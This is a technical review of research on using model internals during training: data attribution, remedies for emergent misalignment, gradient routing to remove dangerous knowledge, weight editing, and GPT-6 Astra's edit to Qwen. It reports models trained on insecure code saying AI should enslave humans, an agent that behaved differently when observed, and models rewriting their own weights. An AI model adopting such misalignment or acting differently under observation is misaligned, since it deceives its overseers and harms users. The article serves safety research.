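Training on the 30% of SciQ ranked highest by the best circuit score gave 87.7% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the full dataset and 84.0% to 85.8% for three random selections. Because the random selections differed by almost two points, the two-point gain over the best of them could be partly luck.

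Lee and colleagues next steered the same model along the circuits to generate new questions, then trained the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a mix of the original and generated questions.

| Training data | Accuracy on SciQ | Accuracy on ARC-Easy (a different science test) |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 83.4% | 76.2% |
| With questions generated by prompting | 82.8–83.7% | 72.1–72.9% |
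| With circuit-steered questions | 83.9–85.8% | 73.5–74.9% |

Steering beat prompting on both tests, but on the unfamiliar test the student did best without any generated questions. Steering also depended on later filtering. In a separate comparison, steering alone raised SciQ accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1%, and steering followed by filtering raised it to 84.8%.

The circuit-steered questions also helped student models from other families. Llama-3.2-1B reached 88.2% on SciQ with them, compared with 86.4% with prompted data and 87.9% with the original questions. Unlike a probe or an SAE, a dataset works on a new model without adaptation. Developers therefore don't have to repeat the search for useful data, although the new model's circuits are no easier to find.

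### Comparison with methods that ignore internals

The best direct comparison on real post-training data is Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from earlier in 2026. DPO on 378,000 pairs had made Ai2's OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant responses and the old refusals over 150 prompts. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the activation difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched the direction of this average. The method extends persona vectors, which do the same for character traits.

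Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%. This was a larger reduction than the researchers got with a language-model judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses, or with LESS, a gradient-based estimate of each example's influence. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The researchers also used the probe to identify which of the 20 models that wrote the data were most responsible for the harmful responses. Dropping the worst four cut harmful responses by 84% without reducing mathematics performance. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

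Rosser and Lee got a different ranking of the methods when they added the harmful data themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned when it is trained on them, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 examples from the mix.

| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
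| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

A judge can easily recognise risky financial advice by reading it, whereas toxicity was only a rough proxy for the behaviour in Goodfire's test. The probe's more dependable advantage is that it costs less. Influence functions, which estimate how much a training document shaped a particular answer, did poorly here even though they track a model's learning more directly than a judge does. Researchers still use them to study where an ability came from, as in the work on social reasoning described in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) combines influence functions with model internals by measuring a training example's influence on a single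 attention head, neuron or SAE feature.

The fish stories are a better argument for using internals, because all the methods in the table need someone to name the behaviour first. Goodfire argues that text embeddings blend every aspect of an example into one vector, and that a language model reading the data has to guess what another model will learn from it. This is plausible, but there is no comparable figure for either alternative to set against the R² of 0.9. SAE features did separate related styles better than linear probes. When Bhalla and colleagues used a probe to discourage one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model also used fewer emojis and tables. Using SAE features reduced this side effect but also removed less of the targeted formatting.

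## Changing what a model learns during a training step

Filtering keeps or removes whole training examples, but one example can teach several things. Goodfire illustrates this with text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Removing the texts would prevent both changes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the useful part of a training step and discard the rest.

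### Splitting a gradient into features

The first task is to see what a step would teach. Let hₜ be the residual stream at token t, and let gₜ = ∂L/∂hₜ be the gradient of the training loss there. If feature k of an SAE has direction dₖ and strength fₜₖ at that token, Goodfire gives the feature a score of

sₖ = (1/T) Σₜ fₜₖ (dₖ · gₜ),

where T is the number of tokens. A feature with strength 2, whose direction has a dot product of −0.3 with the gradient, contributes −0.6. The negative sign means that a stronger feature would lower the loss, so the training step will tend to strengthen it. Attribution patching uses the same straight-line estimate for a model's output. A feature that is inactive throughout the text always scores zero, so the method misses features that the step would switch on for the first time.

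On the pirate text, the step strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So", as well as those for arithmetic and pirate speech. A developer who wants less pirate speech could use the feature labels to find the relevant part of the update. Goodfire calls the calculation "somewhat hacky" and accepts that ordinary methods could handle this example, such as generating arithmetic solutions without pirate speech. Working on the gradient, however, needs no extra data.

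### Why deleting a direction fails

Goodfire reports that removing the gradient g's component along the pirate direction d, which leaves g − (g · d)d, eventually fails to prevent pirate speech. Training on the data still reinforces pirate speech, so the model learns another way to produce it.

This can happen, for example, if later layers detect pirate speech along a direction r that is at 60 degrees to d. A step of size η along r would then raise their reading by η(1 − cos² 60°), or 0.75η, with the subtraction, compared with η without it. Even if r and d matched, the subtraction would block only one direction at one layer.

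*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by a co-author of the first method described below, explains that an intervention is more likely to hold when the model has another acceptable way to do well on the task. Gradient descent generally takes the easiest route to a low loss. If the only route is to get around the intervention, the intervention must withstand all the pressure that training applies. With an acceptable alternative available, it only has to make the unwanted solution less attractive than that alternative. Goodfire calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients.

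The pirate example is a hard case by this standard. Every training response is in pirate speech, so a model that answered in plain English would predict the responses badly. A case is easier when the unwanted behaviour isn't in the training data.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

One such case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With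 the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent in the training data matters more than the code itself. They also followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through training and concluded that stopping early would not be a simple fix, because the model was still improving at the coding task after misalignment began to rise.

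A model trained on insecure code could learn to write such code and otherwise stay the same. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models can learn this narrow solution, but that the general solution, becoming broadly misaligned, is more stable and more efficient. An intervention therefore has to overcome training's tendency to produce the general solution.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

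Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to do this in three steps.

1. Researchers use an interpretability tool, such as an SAE, to find directions in the model's activations, and decide which of them represent unwanted concepts.
2. During fine-tuning, they replace each activation h with h − (h · d)d for every unwanted direction d.
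3. After training, they stop intervening and use the model normally.

The method that Goodfire rejects removes the concept only from the gradient, while CAFT removes it from the activations. With CAFT, later layers can't use the concept to lower the loss, so they learn to do the task without it. Casademunt and colleagues reported ten times fewer misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the training task. Their co-author writes more cautiously in the essay that leaving an alternative open "seems to somewhat work".

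Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise unwanted features instead of removing them. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice to get a misaligned model. They then found the SAE features at layer 20 whose average strength differed most between the original and misaligned models. They tested these features as steering vectors and kept the 20 best of those that made the original model misaligned and, when steered the other way, made the misaligned model behave better.

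They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the term is

λ · ReLU(z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's strength in the model under training and z₀ is its strength in the original. The penalty is zero unless the feature becomes stronger than it was. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies in the other direction.

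Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but at the higher value 12% of answers were incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers above layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, which the training data was meant to teach.

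The finding clearly contributed to this improvement, because penalising random features, or features chosen only because their strength had changed, worked partly or not at all. The 20 features from the financial data also reduced misalignment by an average of 93% in six other kinds of training, from bad legal advice to insecure code. The search therefore doesn't have to be repeated for each new dataset, but each new model still needed its own SAE and search.

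The protection weakened when training went on for more than one pass through the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated why.

- Freezing the later layers did not stop misalignment from returning, so the model didn't need to change those layers to get around the penalty.
- Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's, as the model generated each token, eliminated the misalignment. The cause was therefore at or before layer 20.
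- A new search found other features at layer 20 that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising these together with the first 20 kept misalignment lower.

This is the rerouting that Goodfire warns about, and it happened even though the narrow solution was available. If the general solution is more efficient, further training will favour any route to it that the penalty doesn't cover.

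### Supplying the trait from outside

Another approach is to induce the unwanted trait in the model during training, so that the weights don't need to change to produce it. This can work even when every training example has the trait, such as when all of them are written in pirate speech.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, make this possible for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that extracting one takes only a plain-language description of the trait. For example, to extract a vector for evil, the model answers a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt telling it to be evil and once with a prompt telling it to be helpful. A judge model keeps the cases where both prompts had the intended effect. The persona vector at a given layer is the average activation over the evil answers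 minus the average over the helpful ones.

Chen and colleagues use the vector to screen training data. For each example, they measure how far the training response lies along the vector and subtract the same measurement for the model's own response to that prompt. If the training response scores 4 and the model's own scores 1, the difference of 3 suggests that the example would push the model towards the trait. The comparison is needed because some prompts lead to high scores whatever the response.

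Preventative steering uses the same vector during training. It changes each activation at the chosen layer to

h + αe,

where e is the persona vector for the unwanted trait and α sets the strength. Suppose the model can fit the training data only if its activations move 3 units along e. Without steering, the weights must supply all 3. If steering supplies 3, the weights don't need to change in this respect, and the trait disappears once training ends and the vector is gone. If steering supplies 5, the weights have to compensate by moving 2 units away from the trait.

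Inoculation prompting has much the same effect without intervening on the model's internals. It adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves that request out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested it on an example similar to the pirate one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with solutions in Spanish, written entirely in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used all capitals.

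Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. In next-token training, the push on the correct token's logit is 1 minus the probability the model gives that token. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, while the push towards capital letters barely changes. The same explanation fits the finding that training on insecure code causes less harm when the user has asked for it.

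Tan and colleagues also reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets with a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the models still learned the narrow tasks. But some prompts could bring out the broad misalignment afterwards, including "You write insecure code", which the team had not used in training.

The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In a separate study also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Before training, developers can narrow the choice by testing how strongly each instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour. In four tests, the correlation between that strength and the instruction's later effectiveness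 ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

### Comparing the remedies

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared preventative steering with several methods that don't use the model's internals (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. One of these methods was a KL penalty, which penalizes the model when its predictions differ from the original model's. Another was to mix in harmless conversations equal to 5% of the training data.

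They chose some of these conversations at random and others by a score. If L₁ is the average loss of several misaligned models on an answer and L₀ is the aligned model's loss, the score is roughly

(L₁ − L₀) / L₀.

An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5. A misaligned model predicts high-scoring answers badly, so training on them penalizes misalignment. The team left out refusals because training on too many of them made answers to general questions less coherent.

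The table gives averages over the four datasets. The second column shows whether the model learned the narrow task, so a good method lowers the first and third columns without lowering the second.

| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
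| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Random conversations mixed in | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected conversations mixed in | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Preventative steering and selected conversations prevented general misalignment about equally well. Steering produced more coherent answers but interfered with learning the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected conversations. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

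On harmless tasks, the KL penalty had the clearest weakness. The team made up algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Models reached 30–38% accuracy on these problems with ordinary fine-tuning and about the same with preventative steering, but stayed at or near zero with the KL penalty.

Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own responses. On school mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. Accuracy stayed at 66% with weak steering towards evil and fell to 38% with strong steering. This is probably because the model must write its own responses in reinforcement learning while the vector distorts its activations, whereas fine-tuning supplies the responses. Inoculation prompting and mixed-in data both allowed normal learning.

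Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their penalty offers a better trade-off than preventative steering, inoculation prompting or a KL penalty. They did not compare it with mixed-in data, which did best in the other study. It is therefore unclear whether any method based on internals passes the baseline test for emergent misalignment.

Results on larger models were broadly similar. Kaczér and colleagues repeated their main comparison on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where inoculation prompting prevented general misalignment more effectively but also interfered with the narrow task. Using such methods on the largest models would be harder. According to the essay on internals in training, developers will probably adopt them only for a major gain, because changing activations during training complicates software that companies have heavily optimised.

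### Gradient routing

Gradient routing allows a model to learn unwanted material but controls which parts of the network learn it, so that developers can delete those parts afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask m for each training example or token. If a is a layer's output, the layer passes on

m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a),

where stop leaves a number unchanged but blocks its gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the model's predictions. It only determines which activations the gradient can flow back through.

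In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the learning for the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once part of the network has learned something useful, the model also uses it for related text. That reduces the error on that text, so training is less likely to teach the same thing to other parts of the network.

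Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. In another experiment, the team trained small models on children's stories and routed those that mentioned trees or forests to extra neurons, which they later deleted. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the neurons removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it also made the models worse at the other stories.

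Gradient routing can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid towards either a diamond or a ghost. They wanted it to seek only diamonds, but information about which one it had reached was available in only some training episodes. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to seek them otherwise. With gradient routing, one module learned to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, so the team could then use only the diamond module. With 5% of squares observed, gradient routing performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation.

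Results on a 0.7-billion-parameter language model were less clear. The team routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The team then trained the model briefly on ordinary text and tried to restore its biology knowledge with two examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, so the method had removed some virology knowledge selectively.

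In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by masking the gradients of weights instead of activations. They reserved some attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted subject and treated three kinds of data differently.

1. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved weights.
2. Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
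3. Unlabelled text updates everything.

They used this method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, though training took about 6% more compute. Restoring the model's biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of training text, compared with 85–92 million for models trained on filtered data and 13 million for a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training.

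*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module of neurons to each layer for each sensitive subject. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Depending on which modules the researchers deleted, this one model could perform like any of five models trained on differently filtered data. The performance gap between retained and removed subjects, measured relative to a model trained on all the data, grew with model size.

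A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then a separate low-rank add-on for each sensitive subject, did equally well in this main comparison. But GRAM's modules worked well together, whereas combining several add-ons worsened performance on every subject. GRAM also removed sensitive knowledge more completely than either the add-ons or filtering when half of the training data had no labels, which suggests that absorption also works at this scale.

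Gradient routing doesn't depend on earlier findings about how models work, because developers decide before training starts where the knowledge will go. It therefore provides little evidence on whether such findings improve training. But it does make later work easier, because developers already know where each new model stores the routed subject, while a method based on SAE features requires searching for the relevant features again in each new model.

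Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any of its Claude models. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Some dangerous abilities may depend so heavily on general knowledge that neither routing nor filtering could remove them without also removing useful abilities.

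## Editing weights after locating a mechanism

Gradient routing lets researchers choose before training where a model will store a subject. In a model that is already trained, they have to find the relevant weights first. Experiments on stored facts showed in 2023 that the best place to edit can be different from the place where researchers find the mechanism.

### ROME and the location of facts

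In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes one fact in a language model by editing one matrix. They chose the matrix with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then copy activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.5, the copied activations have restored (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of what the noise removed. On average, MLPs in the early and middle layers restored the most.

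ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream there. The researchers search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, then replace W with

W + (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v\*, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the disturbance to other keys as small as possible.

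ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found the right place to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to overwrite each one at nine layers. If tracing does find the right place to edit, each edit should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact.

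Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located a fact. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

However, there was little variation to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably comes from that layer. Edits there work less well because ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's position, and after the last layer there is no attention left to carry the change to the position where the model predicts the answer. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they used other editing methods, measures of success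 and models, so the small variation in ROME's scores can't be the whole explanation.

Both results make sense if an edit overrides a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose an MLP in layer 16 raises the logit for "Seattle" by 4, and a researcher edits layer 6 so that its output ends up raising the logit for "Rome" by 10. The model now answers "Rome", although layer 16 still adds 4 to "Seattle". Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an override can start at almost any layer whose output still reaches the answer. Causal tracing finds where the old information is, so it need not show which layers would be effective to edit.

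Hase and colleagues tested this explanation in part by making the editing task more like tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the *correct* answer despite noise added to the subject. Edit success was then related to the tracing results, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Overriding knowledge and removing it

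An override is enough when a fact has changed, such as the name of a country's president, but not for unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model. In the example above, anyone who found a prompt that the edit in layer 6 didn't affect could still retrieve "Seattle".

Location should matter more here, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues tried to make models unlearn facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had suggested that MLPs first look up information about the athlete and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name, and that later components extract the part needed to answer the question. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to pick out the later, extracting components. Guo and colleagues instead restricted the unlearning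 to the MLPs that do the lookup.

This made the unlearning more robust and reduced side effects. The models were less able to produce the fact in a different format, such as multiple choice, and further training was less effective at restoring it. The two-stage account explains the robustness. If the lookup still works, the athlete's sport remains in the stream, and a differently worded question may extract it by another route. Hase and colleagues had also found that tracing helped little with erasing facts, but they judged success by the model's output, which can't show whether a fact has been removed or only blocked.

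Most unlearning methods don't target a mechanism in this way. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program examined neurons in models after unlearning and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it. This fits the earlier result that further training restored biology knowledge much faster after a standard suppression method than after data filtering. It also fits Shone and Dunlap's observation that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, since if an edit reaches only a few of them, the others can still produce the answer.

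A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an edit has reached the mechanism. A convincing edit should also have these properties:

- It works on paraphrases and in other formats, and leaves similar facts and unrelated abilities alone.
- It works better than an equally large edit to randomly chosen weights or layers.
- It beats cheaper ways to get the same behaviour, such as different settings or ordinary fine-tuning.
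- If the aim was removal, the old knowledge doesn't return after a little training.

### Choosing layers with sparse autoencoders

One way to improve a model's skill is to fine-tune the model on it, record the change in the weights (called a task vector, ΔW) and add only part of that change to the original model. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to decide which layers should receive the task vector.

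They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT on 3,865 number theory problems. For each SAE feature, they divided its average activation on number theory by its average activation on other subjects, then scored each layer by its highest ratio. They added 0.8 times the weight change from fine-tuning (ΔW) to the 14 of 34 layers that scored at least 4 and kept the original weights in the rest.

Accuracy on number theory rose from 29.6% to 39.4%. Four other subjects improved significantly, including algebra (61.3% to 67.0%) and geometry (30.5% to 37.2%). Intermediate algebra improved less, and precalculus stayed at 20.5%. Adding the task vector to all 34 layers gave only 30.0% on number theory and lowered the algebra score to 58.1%, so choosing which layers to add it to helped.

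It is less clear that the SAE score chose the right layers. Lei and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the 14 layers to 11. Raising the threshold to 4.5 removed the three lowest-scoring layers, and the significant gains disappeared in every subject. Instead removing layers 30–32, which all scored above 4.5, left the number theory gain almost intact and produced significant gains in six subjects. If the score measured how useful a layer was, the first reduction should have done less harm than the second. A hand-picked block of middle layers also improved three subjects. The comparison did not include 14 randomly chosen layers, which would show how much of the gain comes simply from editing fewer layers.

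Lei and colleagues had first tried to use SAEs more precisely, by keeping only the part of ΔW that lay along number theory features. This retained at most 3.5% of the task vector's size and produced no significant gain in any subject, even with an SAE that had 16 times as many features. They attribute the loss to a mismatch between directions in activations and changes in weights. A simpler reason may be that the projections used very few directions. Three arbitrary directions in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional stream should retain about √(3/2,560), or 3.4%, of the vector's size.

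### GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen

The most widely discussed weight edit of 2026 was made by another language model. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra could run Python code on the weights and test Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, a post by researchers at the University of California San Diego, notes that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible fault but did not explain how to fix it. Astra's approach was roughly this:

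1. It read Qwen's answers and confirmed that many of them repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.
2. It wrote four pairs of short texts, with and without repetition, and used the difference in Qwen's activations to find a direction, u, associated with looping.
3. It looked for neurons that write along u and selected 64 in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19.
4. It changed those neurons' output weights and tested the result on practice problems.

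Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 of them, or about 0.016% of the model. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edited weights with the originals and recovered the formula. If W holds the output weights of the selected neurons in one layer, the new weights are

W − 6uuᵀW.

This multiplies the neurons' output along u by −5. A neuron that used to add 0.1 in the looping direction now adds −0.5, so the edit reverses and amplifies the signal instead of just deleting it.

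On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%. The news report *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) also gives results for school mathematics (13.8% to 67.1%) and instruction following (21.0% to 62.3%). Finding the small patch took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, nearly five of them spent waiting for a service to recover. With a budget of 10 or 25 test batches instead of 50, Astra's edits left most of the loops in place and accuracy below 15%. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was only one run at each budget, so how often the method would succeed is unknown.

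### What the edit fixed

The large gain depends on the baseline. Qwen3.5-0.8B can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage. Its developers leave thinking off by default and warn that the model is prone to loops with it on. According to Novaknown's news article *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), one outside user reproduced the low score with thinking on. When that user turned thinking off and kept the same token limit, the unedited model scored 44–52%, depending on how answers were counted, and only 6 of 2,000 answers ran out of tokens. In another replication, with thinking off, the edited model scored 2.2 points lower than the original.

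Takehi and colleagues replied in their FAQ that turning thinking off raises the score but "does not fix the weights". This reply has some merit, because turning thinking off doesn't help a user who wants the model to think at length. They had also written that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". Their control experiment supports this narrower claim. Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, and Astra's edits raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

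Some critics disputed that the method was new. The engineer Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, describes it as what a competent human researcher would have done. ZhiW identifies it as a form of activation steering, and the algebra is simple. If x is the list of activations of the selected neurons, the edited layer writes

Wx − 6u(uᵀWx).

This is the original output minus a multiple of u, and the size of that multiple depends on how much the neurons were already writing along u. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that small weight updates and activation interventions are equivalent to a first approximation. Unlike an activation intervention, an edit stays in the weights, so the model needs no extra software when people use it.

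Astra's choice to take the direction from short made-up texts did matter, since ZhiW found that this worked substantially better than taking it from Qwen's real answers. The UC San Diego group then improved the edit further by training a second vector to set how strongly the edit acts. In a separate test that Novaknown describes, Nathan Barry used Astra's direction and matched Astra's score while changing about 16,000 weights. When he used his own direction, the score was about four points lower.

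### A gradient baseline

Syed compared Astra's edit with ordinary training on equally few weights and with edits in random positions, two comparisons missing from the MIT experiment. He trained Qwen on its own correct answers from the non-thinking mode, rewritten so that the thinking stage ended, and updated only the weights with the largest gradients.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens and thinking on, the unedited model scored 15.4%. Training 140 weights raised this to 39.0%, and training 1,398 raised it to 42.9%. Training the same number in random positions gave 16.3%, so position mattered a lot at this size. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random positions gave 43.4%. For this fault, an edit to 0.016% of the model can succeed almost anywhere if gradient descent sets the values, so the edit's small size doesn't show that it is precise.

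Syed's edit was also in a different place from Astra's, concentrated in the first three layers on channels whose activations hardly vary from one token to the next. Qwen's layers have no bias terms, the constants that many networks add to a layer's output. If a channel has an almost constant value μ, changing its output weights by Δ adds roughly μΔ at every position, which acts as a bias. Syed checked this on a version of the edit confined to four such channels. On 96 problems, adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave 45.8% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for the edited weights and 11.5% with no change. The mechanistic explanation came after the edit, so it can't have caused the gain, but it suggests an even simpler repair.

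Syed then tested both edits under the MIT conditions, counting only answers that were finished and correct.

| Edit | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Answers that hit the limit | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's edit, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Syed's edit, 139,750 weights at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's edit and Syed's half-strength edit | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

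Astra's edit did better at this long limit, but Syed's did better at every limit up to 16,384 tokens. Many answers never finish with Astra's edit, though 77% of those that do are right. Syed's smaller edit lets most answers finish, but only about half of those are right. The looping direction that Astra found behaves like part of a real mechanism, because the selected neurons in layer 15 write about 56% more along it in looping answers than in finished ones.

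The combination scored roughly ten points above the best result for the unedited model with thinking off, although the figures come from different runs. This is the best evidence that Astra's edit does more than restore what changing a setting could. As with ROME, though, finding a place where an edit works didn't show that it was the only or best place.

### Reading weights and rewriting oneself

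Takehi and colleagues presented the Qwen edit alongside experiments in which Astra read networks directly from their weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the edit and the direct reading were different techniques. Astra read raw numbers without tools only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, and used Python for every language model. When it had only the weights of two Gemma models, it failed in all four attempts to tell which one researchers had made sycophantic. It succeeded in all three attempts once it could see attention patterns.

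One of the smaller experiments is more relevant to whether findings accumulate. Astra had to identify the copying heads in three small language models from their weights, and its answers matched the measured heads exactly. Maier notes that Astra used the method Elhage and colleagues published in their 2021 analysis of head composition. That earlier work therefore made it possible to find these heads without running the new models. This meets the carry-over test modestly, since the models were tiny and researchers already understood this kind of head.

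In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) then had models edit themselves. They gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights, without gradients, and a ready-made function for weakening what a matrix writes along a chosen direction. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had reduced its test scores to zero. The 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion one improved from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, again partly because fewer answers hit the token limit.

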